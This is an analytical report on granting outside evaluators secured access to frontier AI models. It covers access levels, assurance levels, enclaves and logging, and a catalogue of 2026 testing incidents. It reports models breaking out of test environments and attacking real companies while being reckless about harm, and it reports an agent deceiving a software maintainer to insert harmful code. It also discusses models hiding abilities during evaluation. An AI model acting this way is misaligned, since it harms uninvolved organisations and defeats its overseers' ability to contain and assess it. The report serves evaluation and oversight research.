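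A rule requiring evidence before access is restricted gives limited protection to researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen sends the same requests as someone who wants to grow it, so her account history looks like evidence of misuse. The developer could meet even a strict evidence requirement and still ban the wrong person. The researcher therefore needs a way to establish her purpose, either in advance or on appeal, and a promise from the developer to take it into account. A safe harbour is meant to provide both. It has to cover her account as well as lawsuits, because she cannot work if she is locked out, even if nobody sues her.

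Someone must then decide who counts as a good-faith researcher. Freedom to Tinker reports that Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the workshop there was no clear framework for determining which evaluators were trustworthy, and in what areas. Commenters quoted in *Facilitate appropriate access to AI systems for evaluation*, from the US government agency NTIA, wanted access for "qualified researchers and auditors who meet certain conditions". Such conditions are easiest for people at well-known universities to meet. Researchers also lack settled rules on what to do when they find a flaw. Carlini said it was unclear whom to tell when a flaw in a model's API affects both the developer and every business that has built a product on the API.

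The AI Evaluator Forum letter sets out five detailed conditions for embedded teams but calls for broader access for independent researchers only in one closing passage. It does say that embedded evaluation should complement other oversight rather than replace it. Without that statement, a developer could cite its embedded team as a reason why nobody else needs to examine its systems.

### The evaluators' own interests

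Evaluators want access partly because their work depends on it. According to NPR, METR disclosed that working with non-public models, and using companies' products without paying for all the computing power, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

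Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 allows too many conflicts of interest. Its employment question covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation. One evaluator for METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, had been discussing a job there, but the checklist still recorded "No". By comparison, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also says the standard cannot address evaluators' hope of being invited back, which may discourage harsh findings. METR and Redwood acknowledged a related pressure in the Hugging Face investigation, where the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted their report.

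An evaluator who hopes to be invited back will probably be too lenient. That is a good reason to read favourable reports sceptically, but a poor reason to refuse access, because leniency does not make theft more likely. The hope of future access influences evaluators so strongly because the developer can refuse them without explanation. If the developer had to justify turning away a critical evaluator, evaluators would have less to fear from publishing criticism.

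An auditor's ties to a competitor can support a specific security or commercial reason for restricting access. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement on that ground alone. OpenAI could have cited the investment as a reason to exclude the firm, and a reviewer could have checked that reason.

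Funding independent evaluation is the harder problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start, so that evaluators could criticise one company without losing their income. But the companies together would still control how much evaluation anyone could afford.

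### Proof of misuse or a reason someone can check

The most serious objection to requiring evidence is that it could allow the first catastrophe to happen. This objection is decisive against the strong demand, which is that developers have proof of misuse before they restrict access. A developer that had to wait for proof could not act on a known weakness until someone had exploited it, perhaps in an irreversible theft. The strong demand would also undermine the critics' own position, because they have no documented case of a developer using security as a pretext and only infer from incentives that it may happen. They could hardly ask for reforms on that basis while insisting that restrictions require documented misuse.

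The weaker demand is still defensible because it allows developers to act on forecasts. In the case of the six evaluators who asked to examine an unreleased checkpoint, a reviewer could not assess the objection that "someone could steal the weights", because it applies to every evaluator at every level of access. A reviewer could check a more specific objection, such as that the evaluators planned to store the model's raw reasoning on their own servers in quantities large enough for a rival to train on. The evaluators could then answer it by agreeing to leave the text where it is.

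In their own documents, the evaluators make demands much closer to this weaker one. None asks for proof of past misuse. Apollo Research calls developers' hesitation understandable and suggests starting with old training runs or small portions of the data. Its terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, let the company request redactions of confidential information, though "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Someone can also support both access and confinement. Hinton also signed a letter calling for AI models to be isolated from external networks and independently overseen, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. Only the September letter goes beyond requiring a reviewable reason, because security is not among its exceptions on access.

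If access is the default, evaluators also get in when nobody can estimate the danger, such as when the developer gives a specific reason for refusing but the reviewer cannot tell whether it is right. That seems acceptable when the evaluators would work through an API and the developer can cut them off, but much harder to accept when they would hold a copy of the weights. The default should probably be weaker when the possible loss is harder to reverse, but the letter does not make this distinction.

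Some honest reasons for refusing access would be dangerous to publish. A developer that has found a hole in its defences, or has received a warning from an intelligence agency, cannot explain its refusal to the applicants without telling attackers where to look. It could explain itself in confidence to a reviewer who understands the technology and has no ties to the company, but such reviewers are scarce. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the systems assurance consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies already.

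## The case for secured access in place of refusal

A third view is that security should usually determine how outsiders examine a model, rather than whether they do. For example, if evaluators might leak a model's raw reasoning from their own servers, the developer can have them read it on its own machines instead. Refusal is justified only when no workable arrangement would reduce the risk enough. Arms inspectors have a similar practice, called managed access, which lets an inspection go ahead while protecting the host's secrets.

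This view follows from the precautionary argument. In the invented example of the six evaluators, secure machines and a restricted interface lowered the added chance of theft enough to make admitting the evaluators the better choice. The developer chooses those arrangements, so if it refuses a team because of the risk, it should be able to explain why it could not lower that risk.

### Matching safeguards to risks

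Hurel and colleagues held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff of frontier AI companies. Their framework covers evaluations of closed models by companies and independent researchers, but leaves out government regulators. They use a matrix to rate each combination of access type and risk type as low, medium or high. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access.

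They rate read access to a model's weights and activations as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure. They consider access to change the model the most dangerous type overall, with a high risk of manipulation, jailbreaks (getting round the safeguards) and harmful use. They rank ordinary queries among the least dangerous types, despite a medium risk of theft through distillation and a high risk of jailbreaks. The jailbreak risk is a weak reason to restrict evaluators in particular, since every customer can send queries too. They call all the ratings indicative and want data from real evaluations to refine them.

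The framework also matches safeguards to the risks. It treats harmful use as a possible outcome of the other seven.

| Risk | What happens | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or distils the model | Systems that block exports, session logs, staff screening, a duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Interfaces limited to the agreed task, review of query patterns, a ban on collecting outputs for distillation |
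| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by adding a backdoor | No separate entry |
| Jailbreak | Someone gets round the safeguards | Sandboxed fine-tuning, time limits on red-teaming, coordinated disclosure |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | Data-loss prevention tools, security training, a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | An attacker obtains an evaluator's login | Hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual activity, a security check on the evaluator's organisation |
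| Access persistence | Access continues after the evaluation ends | Automatic expiry, checks when an evaluator leaves |
| Harmful use | Someone uses the model to cause real damage | Vetting, tiered access, a deadline for telling the developer about dangerous abilities |

The missing entry is odd, because manipulation is one of the main reasons for the high ratings on permission to change a model. But the gap is probably easy to fill. Evaluators can fine-tune (train further on chosen examples) a copy of the model that nobody will deploy and that the developer deletes afterwards.

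Under the framework, the developer is responsible for all the technical safeguards and shares responsibility for most of the others with the evaluator. A developer that has not yet built the technical safeguards may have an honest reason to postpone access, but it can remove that reason by building them.

### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues try to make it concrete. They sort the information a developer might disclose into four types (training data, the set-up of the deployed system, internal test results and safety measures), each of which the developer can disclose minimally, substantially or comprehensively. They then define three access levels by combining the extent of disclosure with the depth of model access and the time available.

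At access level 1 (AL1), evaluators query the model through an API before release. They can also test checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the raw reasoning, and switch the classifiers off. The developer supplies the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and describes its safeguards, but may make only brief assertions about its own tests. Charnock and colleagues think this access is enough for a minor update or a low-risk model but will probably reveal only obvious vulnerabilities. METR had similar model access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

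AL2 adds grey-box access, which lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it selects each next word, and see the probabilities behind each choice. They also receive a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests. This level is meant for models with significant jumps in ability, and Charnock and colleagues consider it clearly feasible for developers today.

AL3 gives evaluators white-box access to activations and gradients and lets them fine-tune the model towards a goal they define. The developer also gives them a detailed breakdown of its training data, its full internal test reports and transcripts, and its rules on which employees can use the model. The paper suggests AL3 for models with very large jumps in ability when the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

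Under the code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. This is their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice or the state of the art is not necessarily enough to comply. Their interpretation also depends heavily on what developers already do. For example, AL2 requires no more information about training data than AL1 because no developer appeared to have disclosed more. If every developer withholds the same information, the state of the art stays low, even if security doesn't require them to withhold it.

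Existing evaluations can fall short even of AL1. All three levels include at least 20 business days of access, in line with the code, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues argue that better access makes evaluations more rigorous. Evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability and, with time to repeat and correct their tests, less likely to report one that the model lacks. A developer that wants to protect information about its training could offer deeper access to the model instead. But one kind of access cannot fully replace another, since even a complete copy of the training data may not expose a backdoor that evaluators would find with white-box tools.

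Deeper access also increases the danger of leaks. Activations and gradients can help someone reverse-engineer a model and, in extreme cases, recover its weights. The authors think that leaks are unlikely and that safeguards from other industries can probably control the risk. This seems well supported for AL2, parts of which developers have already provided, but it was only a prediction for AL3, because white-box access to closed models was still untried.

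### Four levels of assurance

Deep access does not guarantee a reliable conclusion. An evaluator with white-box tools for two days may learn less than one with an API for two months, and either may examine the wrong model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, therefore grades audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. This requires deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors should examine the company as a whole, because a well-controlled public product is poor evidence about a riskier model that staff use internally. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of taking one part for the whole an abstraction error.

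| AI Assurance Level | Length and access | What auditors may still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access, some documents and interviews | Deliberate concealment; abilities that are hard to bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, computing records, incident information, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
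| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware tests, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

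The levels differ most in what auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of its tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use, but they assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors can detect most concealment, provided that their monitoring works and at least one of them is honest and competent. An AAL-4 audit has to be reliable even if the company tries hard to cheat, a standard borrowed from arms control.

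Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in the demand for audits. Even someone who doubts their recommendations can use their scale to see how little a favourable report may establish. An AAL-1 team might report that it found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, but this would not show whether the company has a more dangerous model elsewhere.

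Secured access is also hardest to arrange at the levels of the scale where it would be most valuable. AAL-3 would give outsiders white-box access to every model for years, so it requires much better protection than a three-week test through an API.

### Rooms, enclaves and waiting periods

An evaluator who works on site uses the developer's computer in the developer's building, sometimes with an escort. The computer can block exports and wireless connections, which makes it hard for her to copy weights, code or documents in bulk. But she cannot use her own hardware, or show a puzzling result to a colleague who lacks permission to see it. These measures also don't protect a secret short enough to remember.

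Vetting reduces the chance of admitting someone who plans to steal secrets or is easy to bribe. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. But vetting limits whom an evaluation group can send, and export controls may exclude foreign experts. A developer that does its own vetting could also exclude a critic on a pretext, so both sides should agree on the criteria beforehand.

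Some material may be too sensitive to show even to vetted staff. The developer can instead run the evaluator's query and return only the answer, such as the share of training documents that concern virology. In the simplest version, the answer is yes or no. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once attested to METR that the evaluator's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Developer-run queries keep the underlying data almost completely private, but the evaluator cannot browse the data for something she did not think to ask about, and she has to trust that the developer ran the query as she wrote it.

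Secure enclaves can remove some of that need for trust. An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies her tests, both encrypted. Before either releases a decryption key, the hardware produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, so both can check that this is the program they agreed on. The program runs the tests, and only the agreed output, such as a score, leaves the enclave.

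A secure enclave prevents the evaluator from copying the weights and the developer from reading the tests. But the evaluator may need a new agreement to follow up an odd result, and all parties have to be online at the same time. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tried such enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials involved only small systems that were not in production.

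Logs record who connected to a system, which files they opened and what they did. They can trigger an alarm during a theft and help investigators find the person responsible, but they cannot block the theft itself. They can also clear an honest evaluator of suspicion. The drawback is that evaluators can no longer work unobserved. Developers can combine logs with accounts that expire automatically, so that nobody can use an evaluator's login months after she has left.

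Delayed publication gives the developer time to repair a flaw before attackers learn about it. Meanwhile, the evaluator cannot warn the people the flaw already endangers, so the delay needs an end date. Permanent redactions are harder for readers to assess, though evaluators can tell them whether the missing text matters. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report* that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR and Redwood Research had less freedom after their summer pilot at OpenAI. Reuters reported that OpenAI received their full 61-page report, but the two evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

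A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction. It gives trade secrets time to go out of date before an evaluator joins a rival, and it makes her less likely to go easy on a company that might soon hire her. It also limits her job opportunities, which may discourage some of the few people with the right skills from becoming auditors.

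### One question under two arrangements

Suppose the six evaluators want to know whether the unreleased checkpoint is hiding some of its hacking ability. The developer could let them test it remotely or on site. All the numbers here are invented.

The team works remotely and has AL1 access through an API, with the safeguards off and the raw reasoning visible. It gives the model 400 hacking tasks, and the model solves 30% of them. If the reasoning shows that the model found a solution and decided not to use it, the team knows that the model held back. If the reasoning doesn't show this, the team cannot tell whether the model was unable to solve the other 70% or hid that it could. The statistical margin of error is only about 4.5 percentage points, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the model wasn't trying.

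On site, the team uses white-box tools on the developer's machines. It fine-tunes a disposable copy of the checkpoint on 50 solved tasks and then reruns the other 400. If the score rises to 75%, the checkpoint probably had the ability already, since the copy is unlikely to have learned so much from 50 examples. The team can check this by fine-tuning a weaker model on the same examples. If the weaker model improves just as much, the copy learned the skill from the examples. The team can also compare the checkpoint's activations when it fails normally with its activations when it is told to fail.

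If the score stays at 30%, that is stronger evidence against hidden ability than the remote test could provide, though it is not conclusive. Neither arrangement, as described, gives the team the training records it would need to learn why a model came to hide an ability, or the access to the company's internal systems it would need to learn whether staff use this checkpoint or a different one. The on-site team also cannot take the activations away for other researchers to reanalyse, so readers have to rely on its account.

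The developer keeps the weights on its own machines in both cases. Offering only the remote test protects the developer somewhat better, but the team may be unable to answer its question, and for that question the restriction could amount to a refusal. Secured access is a real alternative to refusal only if evaluators can still answer their questions, or can tell readers plainly what they could not examine.

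### The exposure that remains

Security staff can object that secured access still creates new ways in. Hurel and colleagues find some risk in every type of access and warn that attackers can use even a low-risk type to gather information for a later break-in. A developer that builds an interface for white-box tools gives attackers a new target, even if every evaluator is honest.

This objection is a good answer to the claim that secured access is safe, but it is a weaker argument for refusal, because developers accept similar risks from employees and customers. It is most serious for AL3, where there is little experience to help estimate the added danger. A developer could reasonably try the interface on an older model first, as long as it sets a date for moving to current ones.

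### When the developer can watch the inquiry

Many evaluators are more concerned about what the safeguards let the developer do. The developer can use the logs that might expose a theft to see which files evaluators opened and infer what they suspected. Hurel and colleagues would have the developer review evaluators' query patterns as one safeguard against capability reconstruction. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, say the testing environment should prevent the company from observing or influencing tests.

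A developer that sees the tests can train its next model to pass them. This could happen unintentionally, for instance if logged test questions ended up in the training data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in its *Best Practice* (2026) keeping test questions or answers private to reduce this risk, because models may score higher on material they have seen.

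Supervision can also shape an inquiry more directly. Mother Jones reported that, under terms OpenAI set in November 2026, the company chose which employees Apollo Research could interview. According to Infobae, those terms also required follow-up questions about confidential information to go through OpenAI. Evaluators may also write more cautiously if the company has to approve the result. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

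Enclaves can keep fixed tests private, but they are little help to an investigator who reads documents and follows leads. The developer could show the logs of that investigator's work to its security staff but not to the people who train the model. Better still, an independent party could hold the logs and open them only after an alarm. Either arrangement would preserve most of the protection against theft, because security staff need to know when someone is copying a large file, but seldom why she opened it.

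The developer might still set terms so tight that the evaluators learn almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues propose quick, independent mediation of disputes over access. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they think the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can. That would give developers a reason to look for workable terms, since an unjustified refusal would damage their reputation.

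### Money and staff

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, but their upper estimate for an AAL-1 audit, $600,000, is less than 1% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. A frontier developer could hardly justify refusing such an audit because of its price.

Skilled staff are harder to find. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may have nobody with experience setting up these safeguards, or nobody with time to spare. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. A staff shortage can justify admitting fewer teams at once, but the developer should then give the shortage as its reason, not a security risk.

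Evaluators have less money than developers, and security requirements add to their costs. A small non-profit may struggle to pay for secure storage, staff screening and a formal security check before it starts an evaluation. If developers demand all of this from every applicant, they will mostly admit large firms and a few established groups. Working on site with the developer's equipment can save small teams some of this money, but they still have to pay for travel and months of staff time. At AAL-3 and above, the audited company could not cover these costs, because Brundage and colleagues want payment to come from someone else.

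## Whether outside access has caused security harm

The dispute over precautionary restrictions is partly about whether outsiders with access to confined AI systems have already caused security harm. If they had, developers would have less need to argue from first principles. The evidence available by late 2026 partly supports each side. Models broke into real companies during tests that outside evaluators had set up, but in their disclosures the developers do not accuse those evaluators of stealing or leaking anything.

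The table sorts the main incidents by cause: misuse by a person, a configuration error, or the model's own conduct. A configuration error is a mistake in setting up the test, such as leaving an internet connection open. The model's conduct counts as a cause when it did something harmful that its task did not require. Several incidents have two causes, because an open connection does no damage until a model uses it to attack someone.

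| Date | Developer | Who ran the test environment | What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta | Nobody; approved researchers received the files | The full weights of LLaMA appeared on a public file-sharing network | Misuse by a person, if an approved recipient posted them |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Irregular | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Configuration error and the model's conduct |
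| April 2026 | Anthropic | A vendor | A private group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview without permission | Reported misuse by a person |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic | Irregular | Three Claude models broke into three organisations | Configuration error and the models' conduct |
| May 2026 | Google | Irregular | Gemini broke into three companies | Configuration error; the model stopped when it recognised that the companies were real |
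| Disclosed August 2026 | Meta | Irregular | Muse Spark broke into one company | Configuration error and the model's conduct |
| Disclosed August 2026 | OpenAI | Irregular | A model attacked an outside network | Configuration error and the model's conduct |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Models broke out of a sealed test and into Hugging Face | The models' conduct, through an unknown software flaw |
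| July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs; the institute found no resulting harm | The models' conduct, with internet access deliberately on and some tasks set up wrongly |

### One testing firm, four developers

Irregular runs pre-release capture-the-flag exercises for several developers, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's simulated network and find hidden information. The safeguards that would normally block an attack are turned off, so the safety of everyone outside depends on the test environment being closed. In a small share of Irregular's tests, the environment was open to the internet, and the models attacked real organisations.

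After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations in six of them. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, and then got further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

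Google's cases date from May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had breached one company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model also changed that company's internal system. CyberScoop lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in the affected tests.

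The developers disagree on how much of this was Irregular's fault. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between itself and the firm, and says that either of them could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs more closely. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Time pressure may also have played a part, since evaluations usually leave little time to check a complicated network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the usual turnaround as 48 to 72 hours, during which the firm runs thousands of simulations or more.

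Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and they often described the real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgement in a later assessment, after its researchers had restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run but carried on in most of the restarted runs. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task and that they had been reckless about the harm.

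The models' conduct therefore contributed to the incidents, but Anthropic still believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An evaluator can cut a connection in an afternoon, but nobody yet knows how to reliably train a model not to be reckless. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Claude models still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. For some time yet, evaluators will have to design test environments on the assumption that the model may behave badly.

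Of the five security grounds, these incidents support the one about escape from a test environment, but they are not evidence that evaluators will lose a developer's weights or trade secrets. Irregular, whose customers are the AI developers, says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. Anthropic says its tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The organisations harmed had never agreed to take part in the tests.

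### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in late July 2026, while comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. It gave seven models a hacking challenge, in 122 runs altogether. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

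In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving the project's human maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The percentages come from one difficult four-day exercise and would be a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves elsewhere.

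The design of the exercise was part of the cause. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it. AISI also says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

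Screening the evaluators would not have prevented this. AISI is a government body with its own security team, and developers trust it enough to let it switch off their classifiers. A developer would rank it among the outsiders least likely to steal a model, but that is little evidence of whether its network controls could contain Mythos 5. AISI's security team noticed the activity on the fourth day, through general monitoring not designed for the test, and then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

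### The same failure without an outsider

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is a useful comparison because the test was in-house. OpenAI's models, running in an isolated environment, found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet and then Hugging Face's live systems. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* contrasts this with the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, where configuration errors had already left the internet connection open.

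The OpenAI case shows that running a test in-house does not guarantee containment. If anything, it is more worrying than Irregular's, because someone at Irregular could have found the open connection by looking for it, while OpenAI was defending against a flaw it did not know about. But one in-house failure does not show that developers are worse at containment than evaluators. Developers run far more tests, and a fair comparison would need the number of dangerous tests each side has run.

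Anthropic's searches come closest to such a comparison, and they mildly favour the developer. After learning that its July search had missed the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from its own training and testing. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four had occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner.

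Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports various configuration errors in the company's own recent internal evaluations. Models had made use of some of these errors, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. The same post admits that the company's security work earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live but had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. The worse record of its partner's tests may therefore partly reflect which evaluations Anthropic was paying attention to.

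### Claude Mythos Preview and the vendor

A case from April 2026 bears much more directly than testing accidents on whether an outsider has abused access on purpose. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations, but Bloomberg reported that unauthorised people were using it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays that a small group from a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

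The group reportedly relied on one member who had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work on behalf of another company. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The company added that it had no evidence of access beyond that environment. Its reply confirms an investigation concerning a vendor, but not the details of Bloomberg's account.

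If the account is right, someone with legitimate access let others share it, which is documented misuse even though the group apparently did nothing harmful with the model. It is less clear that this person was an outside evaluator in the relevant sense, because "evaluation" can mean auditing a model for danger or simply rating its answers for a fee. Either way, critics of precautionary restrictions can no longer easily claim that misuse by outsiders is only hypothetical.

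The remedy depends on whether outsiders are using a hosted model or have a copy of its weights. Anthropic or its vendor could cut off the Mythos Preview group's access, and accounts tied to one person and alerts for unusual use could have limited the damage. The group reportedly used the model regularly for weeks or days, which suggests that any monitoring in place did not catch it promptly. When LLaMA leaked in 2023, the approved researchers had copies of the weights, and Meta could not take them back. The only effective protection would have been to keep the weights on Meta's servers.

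### What nobody has counted

Neither side can calculate a rate of misuse from this record, because the disclosures do not give the number of outsiders with deep access to confined systems. The number is small, but without an exact figure, one reported misuse could mean that such access is fairly dangerous or remarkably safe.

The test runs give better figures, but the rates are hard to compare. Anthropic's was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. AISI's was one run in 12. Its higher rate does not show that it was less careful, because all of its runs had internet access, while Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and many of those may have been properly sealed. Once a model has a connection, the chance that it attacks someone could be much higher than Irregular's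 figure suggests.

Even the number of incidents is uncertain. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular gave no total and argued that the disclosures all referred to one underlying issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different one. Adding up the victims across developers' disclosures may also count the same company more than once, because Irregular says that several models attacked the same real domain.

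The Irregular incidents are closer to one failure than to many as evidence of how careful outside evaluators are in general, because one firm made related mistakes for four clients. Each break-in still counts separately when measuring the damage done. Relying on the same evaluator is also a danger in itself, since one evaluator's mistakes can affect several competing developers.

Companies also choose what to reveal. Irregular told Google about the Gemini incidents in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. According to ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google thought disclosure unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised the mistake. Irregular wrote in an August post that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment. A reader at the time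 would have known about three developers but not Google. AISI disclosed more, including the models' names, the number of actions and the dates.

Selective disclosure weakens both sides' arguments. Evaluators who depend on developers for work have reason to keep quiet about their mistakes, so outside tests have probably caused more accidents than are known. Developers also have reason to keep quiet about accidents in their own tests, and may find it easier to disclose an incident when a contractor can share the blame. The January incident went unnoticed until August even though the evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts, and a person who meant to steal something would presumably try harder to hide it than the models did.

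### Anthropic's halt and the rules that followed

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July 2026 and found some in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, including internal ones, before establishing what had happened. It identified the first three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause. External cyber evaluations of pre-release models stayed on hold for longer but had resumed by 31 August.

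This restriction on outside access followed recorded harm and was fairly narrow, covering a type of test in which models had done damage. Anthropic also applied it to its own staff, and lifted it for outsiders once there were new rules. A developer required to show a specific danger before restricting access could have done everything Anthropic did, just as quickly.

The response also came late, about six months after the earliest known incident in January. Someone who favours precaution can fairly argue that waiting for evidence let models break into several organisations. But the precaution that would have helped was checking the internet connection before each test, which Anthropic could have required without denying anyone access.

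The new rules apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic asks these organisations to:

- run tests in a hardened environment whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and verify this before every evaluation;
- look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision;
- confirm that the model can complete the task by the intended route;
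- state in the instructions which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of scope.

Checking the connection would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular. AISI knew its connection was open, so it needed either to block internet access by default or to have live monitoring that could end a run. The rule about solvable tasks would have removed only some of the pressure on its agents, since some misbehaved even when a proper solution was available. None of the rules guarantees protection against an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's models found, but searching for ways out makes the evaluator more likely to find such a flaw before a model does.

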